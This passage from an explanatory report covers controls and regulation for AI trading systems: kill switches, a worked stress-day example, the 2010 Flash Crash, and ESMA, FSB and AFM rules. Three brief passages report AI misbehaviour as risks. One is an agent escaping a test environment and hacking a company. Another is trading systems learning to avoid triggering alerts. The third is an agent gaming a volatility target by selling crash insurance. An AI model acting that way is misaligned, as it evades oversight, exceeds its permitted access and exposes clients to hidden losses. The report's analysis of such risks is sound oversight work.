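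The duty to have a kill function covers only orders, so the firm decides what to do with its positions. Firms interpret the duty differently. Some of the 19 practitioners interviewed for the study described an automatic control, others described a chain of people who intervene, and one said that his firm had no kill switch because it didn't trade on its own account. None of them mentioned who had access to the function. The study suggests that their firms may never have needed to use it, even in a test, though concern for reputation could also explain why nobody brought up access.

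The example fund trades through a broker, so the broker may control the kill function. The fund should agree with the broker in advance who can request it, and rehearse the request on a quiet day. If cancelling every order takes four minutes because the broker has to call someone back, the fund can't rely on the few seconds given in the ladder.

To be independent, an officer also needs to understand the algorithms. One compliance manager in the study thought that very few people outside the trading desk and the developers understood, even in basic terms, what each algorithm did. An officer who has to ask the desk whether an alarm is serious isn't independent in practice. Clear triggers help because the officer can act on them without having to persuade anyone about the strategy.

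An independent officer, unlike the trader, can be too quick to stop the system if the firm blames the officer for losses and gives no credit for profits. The firm can check for this by running the stopped system without sending its orders and recording the profit or loss it would have made. If 18 of 20 stops prevented neither a loss nor a breach, the triggers are probably too sensitive.

The controls must also be out of the system's reach. CNA reports that policymakers grew more concerned about AI bypassing safeguards after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the company Hugging Face. A trading agent should therefore have no password that lets it change the gateway, the kill function or its own limits.

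### One stress day for the example fund

The example fund has €100 million of capital, €25 million in each strategy and no leverage. On the stress day, the correlations rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and each strategy's volatility from 10% to 15%. The double sum gives

fund variance = 4 × 0.25² × 0.15² + 12 × 0.25² × 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.0191

The fund's volatility is the square root of its variance, 13.8%. To get back to 9%, it can keep 9 ÷ 13.8 = 65% of its positions, so it must sell €35 million. Higher volatility alone would have taken the fund to 9.5%, and higher correlations alone to 9.2%. Either would have required a cut of about 5% or less.

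The system has placed no orders, so this is a passive breach. Unless there is further bad news, reduce-only mode is enough, and the system can choose what to sell. Three other findings would change the response:

| Finding | Step | Sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond the breach | Reduce-only mode | €35m today |
| High model uncertainty | Reduce-only mode, with a person's approval for further cuts | €35m today, up to €66m in all |
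| Crowded positions | Reduce-only mode and slow trading | €12m a day for three days |
| Suspected drift | Simpler policy | The same 35% from every strategy |

The larger figure for high uncertainty comes from the earlier formula for exposure. Suppose the fund expects to earn 4% more than cash over the next year, and its risk aversion is 2. With a standard error of 10%, the formula gives 0.04 ÷ (2 × (0.0191 + 0.01)) = 0.69 of capital, so the 9% limit is stricter. If the standard error has risen to 20%, the formula gives 0.34 and the fund should sell €66 million. It should sell the first €35 million without delay, because the limit requires that sale however reliable the forecasts are. Measures of model uncertainty are noisy, so the officer can reasonably ask for a second measure before approving the other €31 million.

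If the positions are crowded, spreading the sales gives buyers time to arrive. But if the fund sells €12 million a day, its volatility will still be 12.2% after the first day and 10.5% after the second. The officer has to record permission for the fund to stay above the limit, and should refuse permission if a lender could demand repayment before the third day.

The officer can also choose which strategies to cut. At a correlation of 0.8, the four are so alike that the choice hardly affects total sales. If only two are crowded, the fund can leave those alone and cut each of the others from €25 million to about €7 million, selling €35.5 million in total instead of €34.9 million. This avoids selling into a rush that has already begun. If the rush hasn't begun, it is better to sell the crowded strategies first, because other funds' sales would hurt them most.

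If the officer suspects drift, the system's choice of what to sell is in doubt. A fixed rule that takes €8.7 million from each strategy ignores forecasts and trading costs, but its results are predictable. When drift and crowding occur together, the handover should come before any scheduled selling, because the policy may not follow the schedule. The fixed rule can then sell over three days.

### Cancelling, freezing and liquidating

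People use "stopping" a system for three actions with different effects on risk.

| Action | What it removes | What remains | When it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelling orders | Trades that haven't happened yet | All positions | The system is sending orders it shouldn't |
| Freezing positions | New trades as well | The full market risk | The data feed has failed, or nobody knows what is wrong |
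| Liquidating | The market risk | The cost of selling | The firm can't finance the positions or should never have had them |

Cancelling orders is the quickest option, but it can interrupt a hedge. Suppose the system is buying €10 million of shares and selling €10 million of index futures to protect against a general market fall. If the kill function acts when the system has bought €8 million of shares but sold only €2 million of futures, the fund has €6 million of unhedged shares and loses €0.3 million if the market falls 5%. The gateway should therefore list unfinished hedges when it cancels orders, and a person or a simple separate program should be ready to complete them.

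Freezing a fund keeps its hedges in place, along with any positions it took by mistake. If returns are normally distributed, a frozen example fund would have a one-day 99% value at risk of about €2.0 million on the stress day, compared with €1.3 million at its limit. Freezing also doesn't meet a lender's demand for cash.

Liquidation can cost more than the risk it removes. Situational Awareness accepted a discount of more than 10% to sell its listed shares quickly in July 2026. The same discount would cost the example fund €10 million, while at 13.8% volatility its typical monthly gain or loss is about €4 million. Selling everything would make sense only if the fund had no time, or if nobody could say what the positions were for.

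The order in which a firm closes its positions also matters. Knight's purchases and short positions were nearly equal, so if the whole market had risen or fallen, gains on one would have largely offset losses on the other. If Knight had sold all the shares it owned before buying back those it was short, it would have been left with a $3.15 billion short position.

### The five-second pause of May 2010

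A sale meant to reduce risk contributed to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American futures markets, published their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). A large investor wanted to hedge its shares by selling 75,000 E-Mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 index. Professional Adviser's *'Flash crash' started by single trade of index futures* puts their value at $4.1 billion. The investor's program sold them in about 20 minutes, setting its pace by trading volume without regard to price or time.

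By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The futures price had fallen by about 3% in the previous four minutes. At 2:45:28 CME Group's exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and then began to recover, according to the official report quoted in Drum (2010).

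The program kept selling until 2:51. If it completed the order, it sold more than half of the contracts after the pause, at over twice the earlier pace, while the price was rising. The price therefore can't have recovered because the original seller withdrew. CME Group (2010) argues that the pause brought buyers back by giving others time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in showing that its own safeguard worked, but slides from a joint meeting of the SEC and the CFTC also show the rebound starting at the pause.

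The timing suggests that the pause helped but doesn't prove it, because we can't know what would have happened that afternoon without it. The market also remained fragile. The trade association FIA reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting near those prices stayed much lower than before.

The five-second pause in futures trading did not protect other markets. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, but according to CME Group, orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. Shares in the consultancy Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after futures trading had resumed. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Exchanges and supervisors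 are responsible for market-wide halts.

For a single firm, the episode suggests that limiting sales to a share of volume isn't enough. Volume in the E-Mini was ten times its average during the worst half-hour. If panic raises trading from €10 million to €100 million, a program that sells a tenth of the volume raises its sales from €1 million to €10 million. The slow-trading step should therefore also have a cap in euros and a short pause after a sharp fall.

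### When a person has to approve

Knight needed an automatic stop, and the futures pause was too short for people to confer. Human approval suits slower decisions. In its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, CNA reports. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the degree of oversight should also depend on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

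In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". Using triggers is compatible with this view, since they select the actions that need a person. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says that the limits of human review at scale had already shaped the FSB's draft.

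The arithmetic supports Breeden. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes 33 hours, more than four people's full working day. If triggers select 30 decisions, one person can review them in an hour. But risk-based triggers go off together under stress. If they select 300 decisions that day, the reviews take ten hours, and many prices will have changed before a reviewer responds.

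The firm therefore has to decide what happens when the officer doesn't answer. If an order would raise the fund's risk, the system should treat silence as a refusal. It should go ahead with an order that would lower the risk after a few minutes, because otherwise an overworked officer could keep the fund above its limit by not replying. On the stress day, this default would let the system sell its €35 million while every purchase waited for approval.

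Good triggers for the example fund would include any order that raises the fund's volatility above 8% or buys an asset the fund has never held. The size trigger should apply to the day's total, since a system can split one large purchase into many small ones. A change to the agent's instructions or tools should also require approval. The FSB's final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that new tools or prompts can change what agents do.

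Requiring human approval only adds delay if the person approves everything. The FSB's draft calls it a common misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. Too many alerts can have a similar effect. Knight's 97 e-mails are the clearest example of ignored warnings, though part of the problem was that no one had been assigned to handle them. The *Insights* interviews also warn of fatigue, but they don't measure how many alerts a person can handle.

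A firm can measure how reliably its officer catches bad proposals by planting some among the real ones, with the gateway set to block them if the officer approves. Suppose the officer rejects 18 of 20 planted proposals on days with fewer than 50 requests, but only 9 of 20 on days with more than 150. Approval then offers little protection on busy days. The firm can add a second reviewer, or set the gateway to impose reduce-only mode when the queue passes 50.

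## What supervisors require and what they can see across firms

A firm knows its own policy and positions but has to guess what other firms hold. A supervisor receives reports from many firms and can add up their positions, but it rarely knows how their systems will react. In the earlier example of five funds with equal holdings, only an authority that combined those holdings would know that an orderly sale takes 100 days instead of 20.

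Most existing rules require each firm to test and control its own system. A market can still fall sharply when every firm has complied, because systems that are individually sound can sell at the same time.

### What counts as algorithmic trading

In February 2026, the EU's markets authority, ESMA, issued a supervisory briefing on how national authorities should apply RTS 6 and MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, to algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). The briefing isn't binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it. But national authorities can use it in inspections, and *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

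ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if software determines the price, size, timing or any other feature of an order except the venue it goes to, even if a trader approves every order. This definition covers much more than autonomous trading. For example, if an agent proposes buying €2 million of shares at no more than €50.05 and a trader clicks to accept, the trade is algorithmic but not autonomous. If the agent only flags that the shares look cheap and the trader enters the order by hand, the trade is neither algorithmic nor autonomous. ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms an exception today.

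Responsibility is harder to assign when a fund trades through a broker, as the example fund does. If one firm's algorithm generates the orders and another firm executes them, ESMA holds the executing firm responsible for complying with RTS 6. CMS says it is unclear how this would work and whether ESMA meant only outsourced trading. It also points out that the rules mainly concern orders sent to trading venues, but many asset managers have no direct connection to one.

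This uncertainty matters more when the software is autonomous. The example fund's broker can block an order that is too large, but it can't test whether the fund's system will sell in a crisis, because it sees the orders but not the forecasts or the policy. The fund could run that test, but under ESMA's reading, the duty falls on the broker.

### Testing again after a change

Firms must retest an algorithm after every material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA's examples include new decision rules, a new asset class, different alert thresholds, a replacement data feed and retraining a machine-learning component.

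A model retrained every month could therefore need twelve rounds of tests a year. An online learner may change every few minutes, so no firm could retest it each time. ESMA partly addresses this by telling firms to manage the risk that small recalibrations add up to an untested material change, but it leaves them to decide when the total has become material. A firm could set a limit on how far the model's behaviour on its probe set may move from that of the approved version, rather than from that of the last version.

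Firms must also decide what to test as a unit. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective and produces observable trading. It warns against treating many instruments and venues as one strategy, and against claiming to have thousands of strategies. If the example fund tested its four strategies one at a time, all four could pass even if the component that divides capital among them was faulty. ESMA counts automated rebalancing as algorithmic trading, so the fund should test that component too.

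The stress test in RTS 6 checks whether a trading system can cope with heavy message traffic. If a firm's busiest hour in the past six months had 50,000 messages, its system should be able to process 100,000. A system could pass while sending bad orders, as long as it handled the volume, so the firm also needs to test what the system trades under crisis conditions.

### Order limits and rented models

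After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and the national authorities reviewed how firms check orders before sending them. Most firms had such checks, but their quality varied. ESMA now distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which warn a trader that an order is close to a limit. Hard blocks are mandatory, and firms must involve their risk and compliance staff when changing the settings.

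ESMA expects firms to apply a limit on order size to the total of a split order as well as to each part. In the first example trade, the system split a €2 million purchase into twenty orders of €100,000. A €1 million limit applied only to each order would let all twenty through. Checking the total is especially important for a system that learns, because it may find that smaller orders get through.

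A firm that rents its software remains fully responsible for it. ESMA wants the contract to give the firm access to data, test documents and records, and the power to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. A firm that rents a large language model can meet the last condition by disconnecting the model. Access to test documents is harder to get, since a small fund has little bargaining power with a large AI company. The model's answers to the fund's own daily questions may be the only evidence of a change in the model that the fund can count on.

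### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act prohibits some AI systems and places strict obligations on those it classes as high risk. It requires limited-risk systems to be transparent with users and sets no rules for minimal-risk ones. ESMA says AI-based trading is not currently on the high-risk list, though that list is reviewed annually. A transparency duty may apply to a system intended to interact directly with people, such as a trading agent that talks to brokerage customers. The Act therefore adds little to RTS 6 for a hedge fund whose system does not talk to customers.

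ESMA also says that algorithms should be explainable and that compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how they work. CMS notes that many AI tools may not be explainable. FMSB's answer is to rely more on monitoring outputs, but this would only partly satisfy ESMA. A firm could meet the requirement for a general understanding by showing which inputs usually change the system's trades, even if nobody can explain each trade.

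### Dutch self-assessments and the AFM's wider worry

RTS 6 requires firms to assess their own algorithms and controls every year. ESMA wants firms to go through the rules article by article and to cover their use of AI. The risk function prepares the assessment and senior management approves it.

In April 2026, the Dutch AFM announced that it would request these reports from a number of investment firms and banks in the third quarter. It asked for algorithms that are explainable and auditable, with clear responsibility for each. It also reduced the number of notifications firms must send, so they now need to tell the AFM only when they start or stop trading algorithmically on a Dutch venue or giving clients direct access to one. A firm could therefore trade with twelve monthly versions of a model before describing them in its next annual assessment, and the AFM might not request that assessment.

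The same month, AFM's exploratory study *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) argued that shared inputs and similar goals across many trading systems can lead to correlated trading and feedback, even when each firm follows sound practices. It also describes a bleak scenario in which trading systems learn which patterns trigger alerts and adjust their behaviour to avoid them. The AFM considers this scenario an unlikely extreme, but a system whose positions cluster just below a limit would be showing a mild form of the same behaviour.

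The AFM intends to supervise well-governed systems more predictably and to look more closely at opaque ones. This approach suits faults within a single firm but does less to address crowding. If ten transparent, well-tested systems read the same news feed, a false headline can mislead all ten. In the experiments by Ross and colleagues, the more capable models were also more alike. The quality of a firm's controls is therefore a poor guide to how much its system would add to a joint sell-off.

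### The FSB's twelve practices

According to PYMNTS, four of the twelve practices in the FSB's final guidance of October 2026 concern company-wide governance, including the board's role. The other eight cover an AI system's risks from its beginning to its retirement.

| Part | What the practices cover |
| --- | --- |
| Governance | The board's direction; policies for managing AI risk; clear responsibilities; learning as the technology changes |
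| Each use of AI | Risk assessment; choice of system; data; explainability; testing and monitoring; human oversight |
| Security and suppliers | Cyber risk; dependence on outside companies |

The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), called the practices a "menu" and said they were not meant to establish an international standard. The FSB's decisions create no legal obligations, so the practices become binding only if a national authority adopts them in its own rules.

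CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB dropped a suggestion to treat AI as "synthetic employees" between the draft and final versions of its advice on agents. The FSB now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For instance, an agent told to keep the example fund's volatility below 9% might sell crash insurance, which could meet the target while exposing the fund to the large losses that an employee would understand the target is meant to avoid.

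Under the draft, firms were to apply the practices in proportion to their size, complexity and connections with other institutions. Staff numbers would be a bad guide to how far a firm should apply them, since Situational Awareness had $16 billion of listed shares but only eight employees.

Under the practice on suppliers, each institution should consider concentration risk, but a firm can't count how many of its competitors depend on the same suppliers.

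### American rules for brokers and banks

The SEC's 2010 market-access rule requires a broker that can send orders to an exchange to check every order, including its customers' orders, before sending it. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes, and the broker must generally keep the checks under its own control. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule.

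The rule suits a failure like Knight's, in which many orders go out within minutes. It doesn't require the broker to judge the policy behind an order, so every order could pass even if a fund's four strategies slowly came to make the same bet.

In 2011, two American banking supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance that dealt more directly with models. They asked banks to have independent people validate each model, to keep comparing forecasts with outcomes, and to do the same for models they bought. The guidance was for banks, so it did not cover a hedge fund that ran the same model.

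### What authorities can add up

Authorities already receive a great deal of data about trades, positions and borrowing. The table gives some of the main reports.

| Report | What it contains | When it is due | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU transaction reports | Trades in instruments that trade on EU venues, with buyer and seller | End of the next working day | Holdings before the first reported trade |
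| EU derivatives reports | Contracts, values and collateral | End of the next working day | Shares and bonds held outright |
| EU short-position reports | Net short positions of at least 0.1% of a company's shares | The next trading day | Smaller positions |
| EU fund reports | Leverage and main exposures | A month after each quarter, half-year or year | Changes between reporting dates |
| US public holdings reports | Large managers' holdings of listed American shares | 45 days after each quarter | Short positions |

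None of these reports identifies the language model or the news feed behind a trade. An EU transaction report has a field for the algorithm that made an investment decision within the reporting firm. But if the example fund's software decides to buy and a broker only executes the order, the broker's report names the fund as the buyer and gives no code for the fund's algorithm.

Even next-day reports are too slow to stop a failure like Knight's, which lasted 45 minutes. They are mainly useful for investigating afterwards or noticing crowding that builds up over weeks. Leverage reports are slower still. Under the European timetable, a fund must report its 30 June leverage by 31 July. In 2026, that deadline fell a day after newspapers reported the sale of Situational Awareness's shares.

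Reports triggered by events arrive sooner. American rules that took effect in December 2023 gave large hedge funds 72 hours to tell the SEC about a loss of at least 20% over ten business days. The Situational Awareness portfolio lost 67% in July 2026. A fund that loses less than 20% in each of three ten-day periods can't lose more than 49% in total, so a fund with that record must have crossed the threshold during the month. Such a report warns the SEC about one fund, and the SEC can then look for others with similar positions.

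To measure whether a group of firms is trading in the same direction, an authority can calculate

herding ratio = |total purchases − total sales| ÷ (total purchases + total sales)

after first netting each firm's own trades. Suppose four firms are net sellers of €20 million, €30 million, €25 million and €15 million of a share, and a fifth is a net buyer of €10 million. The ratio is 80 ÷ 100 = 0.8. Five firms that traded equal amounts in random directions would average 0.375, and a hundred such firms would average 0.08, so the authority has to compare the result with the right figure for the size of the group.

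The ratio is always zero for the whole market, because every sale has a buyer. It is informative only for a subset of the market, and the most relevant subset here would be firms that use the same model or feed. Authorities can't identify those firms from trade reports.

The FSB's 2024 report on artificial intelligence named market correlations and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks and asked authorities to address the lack of data, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. A year later, many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring such risks, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

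### Disclosing shared models and data

An authority could require each firm to list the models and data feeds behind its trading and the trading volume that depends on each. Suppose twelve firms together trade €10 billion a day, and their lists show that €4 billion depends on one vendor's model and €7 billion on one news feed. The authority would then know that a false story in that feed could affect more trading than a faulty update to the model.

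The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors. The register links suppliers to business functions, but it was designed for problems such as outages. To study correlated trading, an authority would also need to know which model version each firm uses, which strategies use it and how much they trade.

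Firms have good reasons to resist detailed disclosure. In 2015, the CFTC proposed requiring certain automated futures traders to keep their source code available for inspection. Firms objected that a leak could expose their most valuable property, and the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020. A list of suppliers is much less sensitive than code but can still reveal something about a firm's strategy, especially if the firm is the only customer of a specialist data vendor.

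Publishing the totals also carries risks. If only two firms use a feed, each can subtract its own volume from the total and learn the other's. If manipulators know that €7 billion a day depends on one news source, they know where to plant a false story. The AFM lists poisoned data among the risks to the whole system. The detailed returns should therefore stay with the authority, which could warn firms about a common dependency without naming its other users.

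The cost of a simple list seems modest. If 300 firms each spent 40 hours on the first return at €100 an hour, the total would be €1.2 million. Reporting every version change would cost far more and would soon give the authority more data than it could handle. A yearly list, updated when a firm changes its main model or feed, looks like a reasonable compromise, although nobody has shown how much this would reduce losses.

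A list of vendors could also mislead, because models from different vendors may still trade alike. An authority could measure this similarity directly by having every firm run its system on the same hypothetical scenarios and report the trades it would make. With 50 firms, the authority could calculate 1,225 pairwise correlations without seeing any firm's code or knowing its supplier. A firm might submit results from a more cautious version than the one it uses, so the authority would need to rerun a sample of the tests on the live version.

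### Simulating the reactions

The Bank of England has been working on simulations with Germany's central bank (the Bundesbank) and the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks. Central banks and supervisors are better placed than academic researchers to make such simulations realistic, because they can start from reported positions and borrowing.

If the authority knows what the funds hold but not how they react, it still faces a wide range of possible outcomes. Suppose every $100 million of sales lowers a share's price by 2%. The authority might have to assume that the funds sell between $10 million and $40 million for each 1% fall. Under the earlier feedback formula, an initial fall of 5% grows to 6.3% at the low end of that range and 25% at the high end.

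Firms could narrow this range without disclosing their models. The example fund can already work out how much it would sell at each level of estimated volatility. An authority could collect such schedules for each major asset, add them up, and compare the total with what the market could absorb. The schedules would be most reliable for systems that follow fixed rules. For a language-model agent, a firm would have to report a range from its crisis tests, and for an online learner that range could soon be out of date.

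Adding up the schedules would still understate total sales if the sales themselves raised volatility, so the authority would need to repeat the calculation with the higher volatility until the total stopped changing. The total would also leave out investors who don't report, such as individuals whose agents trade through a broker.

### Whether to halt a market

The AFM asks whether authorities need additional powers in case interactions between AI models disrupt trading. The factsheet for the AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* describes this as a subject for broader discussion and doesn't propose a specific power.

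Exchanges can already halt trading when prices move too far. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. Such halts work even when nobody knows what caused the fall. This is a considerable advantage because regulators' staff did not explain the May 2010 Flash Crash until that September.

Halts can also encourage selling, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days. On the fourth day, a 5% fall triggered a 15-minute pause, and within minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7%, which closed the market for the day. Because the two thresholds were so close together, the episode is better evidence against that design than against halts in general.

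A narrower power would stop only the systems that use a faulty model. The authority would first need to know which systems those are, which is another use for a list of dependencies. It would also need to know whether the same systems were supplying the market's buyers. If sales move the price in proportion to their size relative to the available buying orders, then

new fall ÷ old fall = share of sales that remains ÷ share of buying orders that remains

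Suppose the systems make 50% of all sales and provide 60% of the buying orders. Stopping them makes the fall in price 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 times as large. If they make 80% of the sales and still provide 60% of the buying orders, stopping them halves the fall (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5).

An authority is unlikely to know these shares while prices are falling. If one system is clearly sending faulty orders, its firm or broker can disconnect it in seconds. When many systems are selling and nobody knows why, a short halt in all trading is safer because it stops all the sellers at once, rather than leaving some to sell to fewer buyers.
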